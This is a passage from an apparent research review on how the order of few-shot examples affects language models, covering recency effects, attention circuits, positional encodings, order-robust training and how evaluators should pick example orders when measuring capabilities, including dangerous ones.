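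Results from their other networks support the second explanation. They trained these networks on 12,000 grid tasks to solve new grids from the prompt alone, using only blocked prompts. On new grids, the networks scored 100% with blocked examples and 23.3% with interleaved ones. Networks trained on rotated grids showed the blocking advantage on rotated grids instead. The advantage therefore depends at least partly on which prompts are familiar from training, and a language model trained on different text might not have it.

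### Grouping by rule and grouping by label

Grouping examples by label can also lower accuracy sharply. Bertsch and colleagues tested this with a long-context version of Llama 2 on a dataset of user requests with 151 labels. With few examples, grouping made little difference, since most labels appeared once or not at all. With 1,169 examples, it lowered accuracy by 25.7 points. They infer that the model needs examples with different labels close together to use them well.

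The two results come from grouping examples in different ways. In a block of blue animals, the color stays the same while the animal and the answer change together, so the block shows how the animal affects the answer. In a block of requests that share a label, only the wording changes, so a model can predict every label after the first by repeating the previous one, without using the text. Such a block also doesn't show how to tell that label from a similar one.

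A second experiment by Russin and colleagues complicates this distinction. Their networks used 32 examples to sort lines by length into categories A and B. The blocked order grouped the examples by label, with all the A examples before all the B examples, and it still helped. Accuracy was 99.1% with blocking and 88.9% without it. But these networks had also trained only on blocked prompts, so the result may again reflect familiarity. The task also had two labels instead of 151.

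A direct comparison would use one model and one dataset in which each example has both a topic and a label, such as positive and negative reviews of films, hotels and restaurants. One prompt would group the reviews by topic, mixing positive and negative ones in each group, and another would group the same reviews by label. None of these studies made this comparison, so their different results could be due as much to the number of examples (9 versus 1,169) as to the difference between rules and labels.

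### When an earlier task gets in the way

Every query in the colour-and-animal task needs both blocks, but when a query needs only the last block, the earlier one may be a distraction. Rød, Streit and colleagues (2026) studied this in *When Context Sticks* with small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They trained the networks to predict the outputs of linear functions, which add up weighted inputs, and quadratic functions, which square the inputs first. A test prompt contained up to 20 examples of a linear function, then up to 20 of a quadratic one, then a quadratic query.

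Without linear examples at the start, a few quadratic examples brought the error on a quadratic query almost to zero. Adding more linear examples at the start increased the error. Additional quadratic examples reduced it again, but each one helped less than the last. The same happened when quadratic examples came first and the query was linear. However, when a prompt had very few quadratic examples, a few linear ones could lower the error.

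Recovery also depended on training. Networks trained first on linear functions and then only on quadratic ones recovered fastest on quadratic queries, while those trained on a random mixture recovered least. The first group did much worse when the switch was from quadratic to linear, so it recovered fast partly because it had specialised in quadratics. No network saw a switch inside a prompt during training, and Rød and colleagues warn against applying the sizes of these effects to large language models. They added and removed linear examples instead of moving them, so the experiment measures how much an earlier task impairs performance, not the effect of reordering a fixed set.

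In studies of larger models, the measured effect of earlier context depends on the baseline. *Multimodal Task Interference* (2026) defines interference as the relative drop in score when the earlier conversation is about a different task instead of the same one. Including history in both conditions controls for prompt length, but same-task history also provides in-context examples, which can raise the baseline score. If a model scores 60% with no history, 70% after same-task examples and 60% after a different task, the formula gives a 14% drop, even though the score after the different task is the same as with no history.

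Coding agents also do worse when they switch tasks. In *Switch-SWE* (2026), agents left a task unfinished, worked on another, and then returned to the first. Their solve rate was on average 11.5 percentage points lower than that of agents that worked without interruption, and GPT-5.6 Sol's was 14.5 points lower. Resuming unfinished work differs from reading worked examples, but the result shows that earlier material on another task can still be associated with worse performance in capable models.

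### Is it teaching or recency?

An easy-to-hard order also puts the hardest example right before the query. A model that relied mostly on the last example would be affected by this order even if it learned nothing from the progression in difficulty.

The selection rule used by Ma and colleagues makes this problem worse. Each example's steps have to match the beginning of the query's steps. If the query takes four steps, the examples might cover the first step, the first two and the first three. The hardest example is then also the most relevant, so the easy-to-hard order could work simply because it puts the most relevant example last.

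In classification, ordering examples by Liu and colleagues' probability score could roughly calibrate the model through recency bias. Suppose a model is biased towards "positive" whatever the review. It gives negative examples' labels a low probability, so those examples count as hard and go last. Recency bias then shifts the answers towards "negative", offsetting the first bias. Comparing how often the model gives each label under the two orders would show whether this happened.

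Comparing an order with its reverse doesn't separate the effect of a curriculum from that of recency. *D.Va* (2025) reports that putting the less informative examples first worked best, the reverse worked worst, and a random order came in between. Either effect would produce this pattern, because the best order also ends with the most informative example.

There is some evidence that the effect of order doesn't depend only on which example comes last. Liu and colleagues' easy-to-hard order beat a random order, but placing the example most similar to the query last did not. In *DSMentor*, however, arranging the retrieved examples by increasing similarity usually beat arranging them by increasing difficulty.

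The best evidence for an order effect distinct from recency is the blocking advantage in Llama 2, though it comes from one older model on one artificial task. In both blocked and interleaved prompts, the last example shares a colour or an animal with at most four of the 16 queries. Recency should make blocking worse, because a blocked prompt ends with a run of examples about only one of the two features, while every query needs both.

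For easy-to-hard orders, the missing control is to change the progression while keeping the last example the same. With five examples numbered from easiest (1) to hardest (5), it needs four prompts:

| Earlier examples | Hardest example last | Easiest example last |
|---|---|---|
| Getting harder | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 2, 3, 4, 5, 1 |
| Getting easier | 4, 3, 2, 1, 5 | 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 |

If the model learns from the progression, the top row should show better results than the bottom row in both columns. If only the last example matters, results should differ only between columns.

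Recency effects can extend beyond the last example, so a careful version of the experiment would use longer prompts and keep the last several examples the same. The number to keep the same depends on how fast the model forgets earlier examples. For the halving learner described earlier, the last three of eight examples account for 88% of the total weight. With a forgetting factor of 0.9, close to what Gupta and colleagues fitted for Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, they account for only 48%.

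None of the curriculum studies here reports running this control. Chung and colleagues came closest, but their method doesn't ensure that the smooth and rough orders end with the same example. Their measure does allow a simple test. Reversing a smooth order puts a different example next to the query but keeps the curvature the same, because the path turns by the same angles in either direction. If smoothness is what helps, the two orders should score about the same. If one is consistently better, something other than curvature is responsible for the difference.

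## Evidence from inside models and from models rebuilt to ignore order

It is hard to distinguish teaching from recency by only reordering a prompt, because both can change the answer in the same way. When a model's weights are public, researchers can directly trace how each example affects the answer and switch off the parts of the model that carry its influence. They can also change the parts that register order and see whether the order effect goes away.

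### How order gets into a transformer

A transformer keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for every token and updates it layer by layer. In each layer, attention gives every other token a weight and adds a weighted average of their information to the token's own vector. A weighted average does not depend on the order of its terms, so the order of tokens in a prompt would make no difference without two additions to attention.

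One cause of order sensitivity is the causal mask, which hides later tokens from earlier ones. The model's vector for a film review can therefore reflect other reviews only if they come earlier in the prompt. The 2024 study *Addressing Order Sensitivity of In-Context Demonstration Examples in Causal Language Models* measured this effect by moving one of ten examples step by step from first place to last and comparing the vectors of the same token. In Llama-2-chat-7B, the similarity between these vectors fell as low as 0.55, where 1 means that they point the same way. In Flan-T5-XL, which has no causal mask on its input, the similarity typically stayed above 0.90.

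The other addition is the positional encoding, which marks each token's position. ALiBi lowers the attention score between two tokens in proportion to the distance between them, so nearby tokens get more weight. RoPE, which Llama and Qwen models use, rotates each token's vectors by an angle that depends on its position, so the score for two tokens depends on how far apart they are.

The 2024 study attributes order sensitivity to the causal mask and compares models with and without one. Each prompt held ten examples, which the researchers tested in 20 sampled orders. They took the questions that a majority vote over the orders got right and measured the share that at least one order got wrong. On SST-5, a film-review test with five labels, that share was 45 to 58% for four models with a causal mask and 7 to 19% for three models without one. On MMLU, it was 18 to 25% with the mask and 10 to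 11% without it.

This is suggestive, but the two groups also differ in training data and fine-tuning. The steadiest model on SST-5 was also the least accurate, at 36%. A better test changes only one part of one model.

### Why the first and last positions have more influence

In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) worked out how these parts combine over many layers. Their theory also includes residual connections, which add each layer's output to a token's existing vector instead of replacing it, so the token keeps some of its own information.

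A three-token prompt is enough to show the main effects. Suppose each token attends equally to itself and all earlier tokens. The table gives each token's share of the influence on the last position, where the model makes its prediction.

| Model | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, attention only | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Two layers, attention only | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
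| Two layers, attention only, weight halves with each step back | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Two layers, even attention, half of each vector kept by the residual connection | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.44 |

With two layers of attention, the first token gains influence because its information reaches the last position by several routes. The third token attends to it directly, and also attends to the second token, which has already absorbed part of the first. Earlier tokens can't attend to later ones, so the causal mask favours early positions, and more so with each layer. An encoding that gives more weight to nearby tokens counteracts this, as in the third row, and so does a residual connection, which preserves the last token's own information. In the bottom row, the first and last tokens both have more influence than the middle one.

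Herasimchyk and colleagues prove general versions of these three effects, under a mild condition on the attention weights. They then compared the theory's predictions with the measured influence of each input token, in 30 combinations of model and dataset. The average gap between the predicted and measured profiles was 0.09, against 0.62 for an earlier theory without residual connections. (The gap is a Wasserstein distance, which measures how far influence would have to move along the prompt to turn one profile into the other.)

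The theory leaves out the layers that process each token separately, and it describes averages over many texts. It predicts how much influence a position has, but not which answer the example in that position will favour. A model that gives the last example extra weight could become either more or less likely to answer with that example's label.

A layer-by-layer measurement seems at first to contradict this picture. In *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026) slid a ten-word window over eight texts so that the same words passed through every position. They then computed how much each position contributed to the next-word prediction. In all four models tested, recent positions grew steadily more important with depth, while the first positions mattered mainly in early layers. By the final layer, the last word had nearly all the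 importance.

The two results are compatible. A model predicts from the vector at the last position, so by the final layer that vector must contain everything the model uses, including information from the first word. Rahimi and colleagues measured where the information is at each layer, while Herasimchyk and colleagues measured which input token it came from. The profiles were almost identical in natural and scrambled text (a correlation above 0.99), which is good evidence that position matters apart from content.

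### A circuit for labelling sentences

Gao, whose study came up earlier for its heads that suppress the latest label, followed the examples in a few-shot prompt all the way to the answer. The main model was Qwen3-4B-Base, and the prompts looked like this:

```
The train left an hour late -> bar
Our host cooked a superb dinner -> foo
...
The hotel lost my booking ->
```

Nothing in the model's training links "bar" to complaints, so it has to get the link from the prompt. The study scores each prompt by its margin, the natural log of the correct label's probability minus the natural log of the other label's probability. Each unit of margin, called a nat, multiplies the odds of the correct label by about 2.7, so a margin of 0 means even odds, 0.7 means about 2 to 1, and 2 means about 7 to 1.

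Attention heads in the middle layers first copy the class of each sentence, such as complaint or praise, into the vector of the label that follows it. That vector then works as a memory slot, with the class as its address and the label as its content. To check this, Gao replaced one sentence with a sentence of the other class and kept its label. This moved the margin by 2.87 nats, of which 2.35 came through the slots' addresses. Replacing it with another sentence of the same class moved the margin by only 0.08 nats.

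When the model reaches the query, about ninety "reader" heads in the upper layers compare the query's class with the addresses and copy the labels that match. Switching off twenty of them lowered the margin by 0.74 nats, while switching off twenty random heads from the same layers raised it by 0.02.

Order has its effect at the reading step, where the reader heads' attention scores rise by 0.5 to 0.85 nats from the first slot to the last. The last slot therefore gets about 1.6 to 2.3 times the weight of an equally good match in the first slot. If the scores rise evenly over twelve examples, each example counts 93 to 96% as much as the one after it. This is slower forgetting than Gupta and colleagues fitted to any of their models on coin flips, but an example's attention weight in one set of heads is not the same as its weight on the final answer.

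Another 24 heads, which Gao calls brakes, do the opposite and lower the score of the label shown last. Switching them off raised the margin by 1.39 nats, which multiplies the odds of the correct label by four. Switching off 24 random heads raised it by 0.22 nats. But without the brakes, the model preferred whichever label came last. The brakes therefore cancel most of the model's recency bias, but they also make it much less confident in correct answers.

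The two strong opposing effects cancel only on average, and can leave a large remainder in any one prompt. Shuffling twelve examples left the mean margin unchanged but moved the margin by more than a nat on half of the prompts. The average margin on prompts of this length was only 0.68 nats, so a fall of one nat would turn a typical right answer into a wrong one.

The balance also depends on the number of examples. With six, the brakes outweigh the readers' recency and the model is biased against the last label, while with twelve the two roughly balance. This matches Tan and colleagues' finding that anti-recency bias faded as prompts grew longer. If the balance also differs between models, that would help explain why Lu and colleagues found no label pattern that was bad for every model.

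Other models have the same parts, arranged differently. In Llama-3.2-3B, switching off 24 brakes raised the margin by 1.90 nats, while switching off random heads raised it by 0.12. But no single head in the layers tested changed the margin by more than 0.12 nats. In SmolLM3-3B, three heads account for most of the order effect. Brakes also appear in Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters.

The origin of the brakes is still unknown. Gao expected fine-tuning on prompts with many examples to strengthen them, because recency should do more harm in such prompts. But switching off the brakes raised the margin by 1.32 nats after that training, compared with 1.44 nats after training on prompts with few examples.

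The study tests a narrow task in base models of 3 to 4 billion parameters. Its prompts use short sentences and two labels, with at most twelve examples in the main experiments. The same heads still retrieve labels in the instruction-tuned Qwen3-4B, but the measurements of order come from base models. The account may also not extend to much longer prompts, since a formula for the readers' attention that fitted prompts with twelve examples failed on prompts with eighteen.

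Within these limits, the circuit gives little reason to expect that ordering examples from easy to hard would help. Gao found no step that resembles fitting a rule. The model looks up labels by class, and each slot gets its class mainly from its own sentence, so an easy example has no obvious way to prepare the model for a harder one. Labelling short sentences may be too simple a task to need such preparation.

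### Changing the position numbers

Chlon and colleagues tested positional encodings in Qwen2.5-7B by changing only the position number attached to each token, leaving the trained weights and the text of the prompt alone. In one condition, the numbering restarted at the beginning of every example, so all the examples appeared to occupy the same place. In another, each example got a random offset. Every prompt had 16 examples, and the researchers ran each of 64 test items with the examples in 16 orders.

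They used two tasks. In one, the model predicts the next item of a sequence whose order carries no information. In the other, the first example determines the answer, so a model that ignores order must fail.

| Task | Position numbers | Variance across orders (thousandths) | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order carries no information | normal | 5.11 | 0.616 |
| Order carries no information | restarted in each example | 0.24 | 0.636 |
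| Order carries no information | random offsets | 5.34 | 0.683 |
| First example decides | normal | 2.17 | 0.124 |
| First example decides | restarted in each example | 10.49 | 0.660 |
| First example decides | random offsets | 20.20 | 0.379 |

On the first task, restarting the position numbers for each example cut the variance by a factor of 21 and raised the loss by only 0.020 nats. Random offsets also disturbed the numbering but didn't reduce the variance, so the improvement came from giving all the examples the same positions. The causal mask was in place throughout, so most of the order effect in this task must have depended on the positional encodings.

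On the second task, the same change lowered the geometric mean probability of the right answer from 0.88 to 0.52. Restarting the numbers removes meaningful order as well as the errors.

Chlon and colleagues also trained four-layer transformers from scratch on coin flips, using one of four kinds of positional encoding or none. The variance across orders was between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁶ with an encoding, but about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ without one, which is zero up to rounding error. They conclude that order sensitivity comes from the encoding, not the transformer architecture.

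That conclusion goes too far. In a four-layer network with a causal mask, the vector for each flip depends on which flips came before it, even without positional encodings. Predictions that are identical in every order therefore imply that these networks had no causal mask. The experiment shows what happens without positional encodings or a causal mask, so it can't show that the mask is harmless.

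Among the networks that had positional encodings, even the largest variance was thousands of times smaller than Qwen's, though the tasks were not identical. A network that can detect order may learn to ignore it almost completely if order never carried information in its training data. Language models, however, learn from text in which order nearly always matters.

Chen, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Positional Information Matters for Invariant In-Context Learning*, trained a small 12-layer transformer to predict the outputs of linear functions, giving every example the same positional encoding from the start. The model was about as accurate as standard regression methods, and it kept this accuracy far better than an ordinary transformer when test inputs came from a different range than the training inputs. In this setting, removing the position information did not reduce accuracy. They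 don't report how much the predictions still varied with order. Because the model still processes examples one after another, they say only that it respects order invariance "better".

The same paper tested DeepSet, a simpler network that encodes each example separately and averages the results, so its answer can't depend on order. It was more accurate than the ordinary transformer when the shift in inputs was large but less accurate when the shift was moderate, so ignoring order is evidently not enough to make a model reliable.

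### Training a model to ignore order

Fine-tuning is a different test because it can leave both the mask and the encodings in place. If order sensitivity still falls, neither the mask nor the encodings make that sensitivity unavoidable.

The consistency training in the 2024 study has two goals, neither of which requires correct answers. The first is to give an example the same vectors wherever it appears, by pulling them towards the vectors it would have in last place, where they can include information from all the other examples. The second is to make the model's final vector the same for every order of the examples. The table shows results for Llama-2-chat-7B with ten examples. Its second column gives the share of questions for which the majority vote was right but at least one order produced a wrong answer.

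| Task | Some order wrong, before → after | Majority-vote accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, five labels (SST-5) | 56.6% → 15.9% | 50.1% → 51.8% |
| Duplicate questions (QQP) | 74.9% → 9.5% | 66.5% → 69.7% |
| Next term of a number sequence | 37.9% → 17.4% | 24.6% → 25.7% |
| Rounding numbers | 35.3% → 9.9% | 20.5% → 20.8% |

Sensitivity fell sharply with no loss of accuracy, though it fell less in longer prompts. With 50 examples on SST-5, the share fell only from 64.3% to 38.5%.

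In *PEARL*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3-8B on the example orders that lowered its performance most. A second network proposes a difficult order for each training prompt, the language model learns to answer correctly in that order, and the second network then searches for another difficult one. They trained on 13 tasks and tested on four others, including commonsense questions and dialogue, with 100 questions each. They also tested three alternatives, two of which appear here. The scores measure overlap with the reference answer when the prompt contains four examples.

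| Training | Average over orders | Worst order for each question | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 59.7 | 30.6 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning with shuffled examples | 57.7 | 31.8 | 25.9 |
| Consistency training | 58.6 | 33.0 | 25.6 |
| Training against difficult orders | 63.1 | 39.6 | 23.5 |

Training against difficult orders gave the highest average and worst-case accuracy. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, it raised the worst case by 9.0 points and the average by 3.4, so the gap between them shrank by 5.6 points, or less than a fifth. The gap also shrank by less than a fifth with two or three examples.

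The worst-case column takes the worst of 24 orders separately for each question, so it overstates the harm that any one order does, and no single order scores as low as 30.6. Like the range, the worst-case score depends on the number of orders. With two examples, and so only two orders, ordinary fine-tuning had a worst-case score of 49.4.

Consistency training did much less here than in the 2024 study. That study drew its training and test questions from the same dataset, while Chen and colleagues tested on new tasks, some of which require free-text answers. The two studies also measure sensitivity differently, so their numbers aren't directly comparable. Still, the contrast suggests that a model can learn to ignore order on a familiar task without learning to ignore it in general.

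Chen and colleagues nearly closed the gap between average and worst-case error when they trained a small transformer from scratch on linear functions. With five examples, ordinary training gave an average error of 1.28 and a worst-case error of 5.03, while training against difficult orders gave 0.87 and 1.33. The transformer had an ordinary causal design, which didn't prevent it from becoming nearly insensitive to order. The gap that remained in Llama-3-8B was larger, plausibly because a short round of fine-tuning can't undo what the model learned from an enormous amount of ordered text. Linear functions are also a much easier problem.

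### Can a model put the examples back in order?

A model could guarantee the same answer for every order of its examples by sorting them, say alphabetically, before answering. Alur, Hays and colleagues (2025), in *The Impossibility of Inverse Permutation Learning in Transformer Models*, asked whether a transformer with a causal mask can do this. They simplified the task by giving the model the shuffled list and an exact description of the shuffle, so that it only had to restore the original list.

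They proved that a simplified transformer with only attention layers can't restore a shuffled list to its original order, at any depth. Suppose the list reads B, A and the original was A, B. The vector in first position must end up holding A, but A is in second position, and the mask prevents information from moving from a later position to an earlier one. The same problem arises with every shuffle, because at least one item always lands after the place it has to return to.

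Two layers are enough to avoid the limit in the proof if the model either drops the mask or keeps it and adds blank scratch tokens after the list. In a small trained model, removing the mask raised accuracy from chance to nearly perfect. Scratch tokens work because they come after all the items, so each one can retrieve the item that belongs in its place, and together they hold the restored list.

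Sorting the examples is only one way to ignore their order, so the theorem doesn't show that a model with a causal mask must be sensitive to order. The Bayesian learner described earlier needs only the count of each label, and a query that comes after all the examples can use every one. The theorem also concerns what some setting of the weights could compute, which is little evidence of what training produces.

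Alur and colleagues suggest that scratch tokens may partly explain why written reasoning helps language models. A model that writes before it answers could restate the examples in a standard order, though their paper doesn't test whether models do this. Writing first doesn't always remove the effect of order, since Chung and colleagues found that accuracy varied with order in Qwen3-14B, which reasons at length before answering.

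### Where internal and behavioural evidence meet

The circuit helps explain why calibration can remove so much of an order effect. To the extent that a query affects the readers only through its class, reordering the examples can change only the model's preference for "foo" when the query is praise and its preference for "foo" when the query is a complaint. Suppose these are +3 and +0.5 nats in one order and −0.5 and −3 in another. The model answers "foo" to everything in the first order and "bar" to everything in the second. But the two preferences are 2.5 nats apart in both orders, and a new cut-off for each order makes every answer correct. Zhou and colleagues' result on sentence pairs, where the order hardly mattered after batch calibration, fits this pattern. None of the studies here tested calibration and the circuit on the same model.

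Internal and behavioural studies also both indicate that the type of order matters. Ok and Lee found that the causal mask explains the effect of moving a whole passage, while Chlon and colleagues found that position numbers account for most of the effect of reordering simple observations. The difference makes sense because answer options are hard to encode properly before the passage they refer to, whereas each coin flip can be understood without the others. Labelled sentences may fall between these two cases. Restarting the position numbers in a prompt of ordinary text examples would show how much of their order effect remains.

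Neither kind of evidence yet explains order effects in long reasoning. Gao's circuit ends in a single token, which the model copies from a label in the prompt. The answer to a new maths problem is usually not in the prompt, and the problem has no pair of labels whose margin a researcher could measure. The redesigned models were tested with labels, numbers and short texts, and even the two arithmetic tasks in the consistency study required only an answer, with no written solution.

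Long solutions are also harder to interpret because every token the model writes becomes part of its input. A small change in the model's preference at one early word can decide whether it sets up an equation or tries a few values, which can lead to a completely different solution. The behavioural studies record only the final score, so they don't show whether example order affects a few early choices or keeps influencing the model throughout.

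An experiment could separate these possibilities using a problem on which two example orders, A and B, reliably lead to different final answers over repeated runs. The experimenter would copy the first few lines of a solution produced under order A into the prompt with order B, then let the model finish. If the model reaches the usual answer for order A, the order acted mainly through the opening of the solution. If it returns to the usual answer for order B, the examples are still affecting its later steps, and the search for the responsible heads should begin with those steps.

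## Capability elicitation and the choice of order

An evaluator who runs a test with the in-context examples in several orders gets several scores and usually has to report one. Suppose a model attempts five programming tasks with the same examples in four orders.

| Task | Order A | Order B | Order C | Order D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | solved | solved | solved | solved |
| 2 | solved | solved | solved | failed |
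| 3 | failed | solved | failed | failed |
| 4 | failed | failed | failed | solved |
| 5 | failed | failed | failed | failed |
| Score | 40% | 60% | 40% | 40% |

The model's average score across orders is 45%, and its score with the best single order is 60%. If a task counts as solved when the model solves it with at least one order, the score is 80%. Which figure to report depends on what the test is for.

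### Average, best order or any order

Average accuracy across orders is the appropriate measure for forecasting ordinary use. Someone who pastes four old emails into a prompt to show a model how to sort new ones won't test all 24 possible orders first. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) recommends mean accuracy for typical performance and worst-case statistics for assessing risk. An average over random orders only approximates ordinary use, because people may group their examples by label or put the obvious cases first.

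Testing for a dangerous ability requires capability elicitation, the effort to get a model to show the best performance it is capable of. The highest score is the worst case because the harm comes from what the model can do. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) defines the target as the score a model could probably reach with about as much extra work as a motivated bad actor would put in, including fine-tuning, prompting and more computation per answer. Such an actor can also reorder the examples in a prompt, so the highest score found across orders is a better measure of the risk than the average, which understates it.

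Some evaluators need both numbers. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires elicitation to match both the abilities of potential misusers and the model's expected use, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025).

The case for the best order assumes that the bad actor can tell which order is best. Someone who wants code that breaks into a computer can run the code to check whether it works. They need only one success per task, from any order, so the 80% figure is the closest to what they could obtain. (Running order B four times might also solve more tasks than running it once, so a fair comparison gives a single order the same number of attempts.) Someone who can't check the answers gains nothing from having 20 different ones, and without labelled questions they can't search for the best order either. For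 them, the average may be a better estimate of what they could obtain.

A favourable order can also occur by chance. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* distinguishes using elicitation to bound what a human adversary could get out of a model from using it to bound what ordinary inputs might unlock. A widely used model receives examples in a vast number of orders that nobody chose, so an order effect that appears in one prompt in ten thousand will come up regularly.

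When an evaluator compares two models, giving both the same single order may favour one by luck, since Lu and colleagues found almost no relation between the orders that suited their two GPT-3 models. The evaluator can instead average each model's score over the same set of orders, which compares the models in typical use, or search for a good order for each model separately with the same budget, which compares what a determined user could get.

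### How to find a good order

Lu and colleagues looked for good orders without any labelled questions beyond the four examples in the prompt. Their method has four steps.

1. Put the examples in all 24 orders and let the model continue each prompt, so that it writes new inputs in the same style.
2. Pool these invented inputs and discard the labels the model gave them, which may be wrong.
3. For each order, have the model label every input in the pool, and compute the share p(v) that gets each label v.
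4. Score the order by the entropy of these shares, −Σ p(v) log₂ p(v), and keep the four orders with the highest scores.

Entropy is highest when the model uses all labels equally often. With two labels, an even split scores 1 bit, and an order that makes the model call 95% of the inputs "positive" scores 0.29 bits. The rule therefore discards orders that push the model towards one label, the main fault of the bad orders in their study. A second version measures the entropy of each prediction and averages the results, so it penalises orders that make the model overconfident.

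Averaged over models and tasks, the first version raised accuracy by a relative 13% and the second by 9.6%. The gain depended heavily on the model. Over the eleven tasks, the first version raised the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 from an average of 61.8% to 69.4%, but the largest GPT-3 only from 80.6% to 81.7%. The rule assumes that the correct labels are balanced, and an order that made the model answer at random would score well. The rule also needs a fixed list of labels, so it can't rank orders for a maths problem.

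An evaluator with spare labelled questions can measure the accuracy of each order directly. Li and colleagues did this for 128 orders, using a development set (labelled questions kept apart from the test). The order they chose reached 99% of the accuracy of the oracle (the order that did best on the test itself) in classification, and more than 95% in tasks with free-form answers. About 250 development questions worked nearly as well as 1,000.

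Those percentages overstate how much the search helps, because on GSM8K the average order already reaches 92% of the oracle's accuracy. The share of the possible gain that the search captured is more informative. The table averages over the models tested on each task, eleven for GSM8K and five for each of the other two. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU.

| Task | Average order | Chosen order | Oracle | Share of the gain captured |
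|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 42.6% | 44.3% | 46.4% | 45% |
| MMLU-Pro | 24.0% | 25.2% | 27.5% | 34% |
| MATH | 14.6% | 17.3% | 18.8% | 65% |

The chosen orders were of no use on another task. Over nine models, GSM8K accuracy was 43.9% with the best order for GSM8K, 40.0% with an average order, and 40.0% with the best order for MATH. In the other direction, the best order for GSM8K scored 14.5% on MATH, where an average order scored 14.8%. (Some of the baselines are doubtful. The paper gives one DeepSeek model's average on GSM8K as 68.3% in one place and 16.6% in another.)

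This failure was close to inevitable if each task kept its own examples, as in the rest of the study. Only a way of shuffling an alphabetical list could carry over, such as "put the sixth example first and the second one next", and that is meaningless for a new set of maths problems. A more useful test would keep the examples and change the kind of question, so that evaluators could learn whether a prompt tuned on harmless questions also works on sensitive ones. That seems unlikely to work well, because *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes current elicitation methods as poorly transferable across models and tasks.

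Batorski and Swoboda (2026), in *PLR*, replaced the random search with one that learns as it goes. Their method gives each example a weight. To build an order, it draws the first example with probability proportional to its weight, then draws the second from the remaining examples in the same way, and so on. If w₁ is the weight of the example in first place, w₂ the weight of the one in second place, and so on, then

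P(order) = w₁/(w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ) × w₂/(w₂ + … + wₙ) × … × wₙ/wₙ

A Plackett–Luce distribution produces an order by drawing examples one at a time, each with probability proportional to its weight among those left. With three examples of weight 4, 2 and 1, the order from heaviest to lightest has probability 4/7 × 2/3 = 0.38, and the reverse has probability 1/7 × 1/3 = 0.05. One search method starts with equal weights, samples a batch of orders, and scores them on training questions. It keeps the best fifth and adjusts the weights to make those orders more likely. After several rounds, it draws a few orders from the final distribution and picks the one that does best on separate validation questions.

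One set of weights can encode that an example belongs early, but not that example A should come right before example B. Batorski and Swoboda therefore also used a mixture of four distributions. The table compares the mixture's results with those of an unsearched order and a random search over the same number of candidates, averaged over prompts with 4, 8, 16 and 32 examples.

| Tasks | Unsearched order | Random search | Learned distribution |
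|---|---|---|---|
| Five classification tasks, two models | 73.1% | 75.4% | 76.6% |
| Three maths tasks, one model | 36.2% | 37.3% | 38.9% |

The order was chosen without using the test questions, so selection doesn't inflate these gains. In classification, random search accounted for about two thirds of the improvement. About half of what the learned distribution added came from one task, Subj. The models had only 7 and 8 billion parameters.

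Lu and colleagues' entropy rule did worse than random search in this study, but the comparison may be unfair because Batorski and Swoboda describe the rule as favouring orders that make the model confident, which is the reverse of the original rule.

### How much of the lead survives on new questions

The order that wins a search is usually both better than average and lucky on the questions used. Suppose accuracy across orders follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest of 128 draws averages 2.6 standard deviations above the mean, so the best order will appear to beat the average by about 5.2 points.

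If a quarter of the variance is chance, as in the earlier example with two test sets, three quarters of this lead should remain:

lead on new questions = 5.2 × 3/4 = 3.9 points

An evaluator who chose and scored the order on the same questions would therefore overstate its accuracy by 1.3 points.

The size of the development set also matters, because chance variance is inversely proportional to the number of questions. In this table, the real variance stays at 3, and the chance variance is assumed to be 1 with 500 questions.

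| Development questions | Apparent lead of the best of 128 orders | Lead on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.3 points | 2.8 points |
| 250 | 5.8 points | 3.5 points |
| 500 | 5.2 points | 3.9 points |
| 1,000 | 4.9 points | 4.2 points |

A search on fewer questions tends to choose a worse order, with a larger apparent lead and a smaller real one. In the last column, going from 250 questions to 1,000 adds only 0.7 points, which fits Li and colleagues' finding that accuracy levels off after about 250.

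Trying more orders brings diminishing returns. When 500 development questions are used to choose the order, the best of ten scores 2.3 points above average on new questions, the best of 128 scores 3.9 above, and the best of 1,000 scores 4.9 above. The best of all 40,320 possible orders of eight examples would be about 7 points above average if scores still followed the bell curve that far out. The best order found therefore depends on how extensive the search is. The DeepMind report similarly notes that elicitation in general can always be improved further, so there is no clear place to stop.

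To deal with selection luck, the International Network's guidance has evaluators split the questions three ways: two to five for exploring by hand, 70 to 80% for tuning the prompt, and 20 to 30% only for the final score. The guidance calls tuning and reporting on the same data "one of the most common and consequential mistakes in capability elicitation".

On a small benchmark, this split makes the final score imprecise. If a test has 500 questions and the evaluator keeps 125 for the final score, a model with 60% accuracy has a standard error of 4.4 points, which is larger than the gain from the search. In the guidance, the percentages are a rule of thumb, and the absolute number of questions matters more. An evaluator could instead split the test in half, choose an order on each half, score it on the other half, and average the two scores. Every question then counts towards the result, but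 the result measures the search procedure rather than one particular order.

Luck affects the result of a search less when the search is short. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), strong models wrote scaffolds, the code and instructions that steer a model through a task, for weaker models. They typically checked their work five times against 5% of the questions. Scores on that subset differed from scores on the full test by about 2 points on average, and further checks brought no clear benefit.

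### Order against stronger methods

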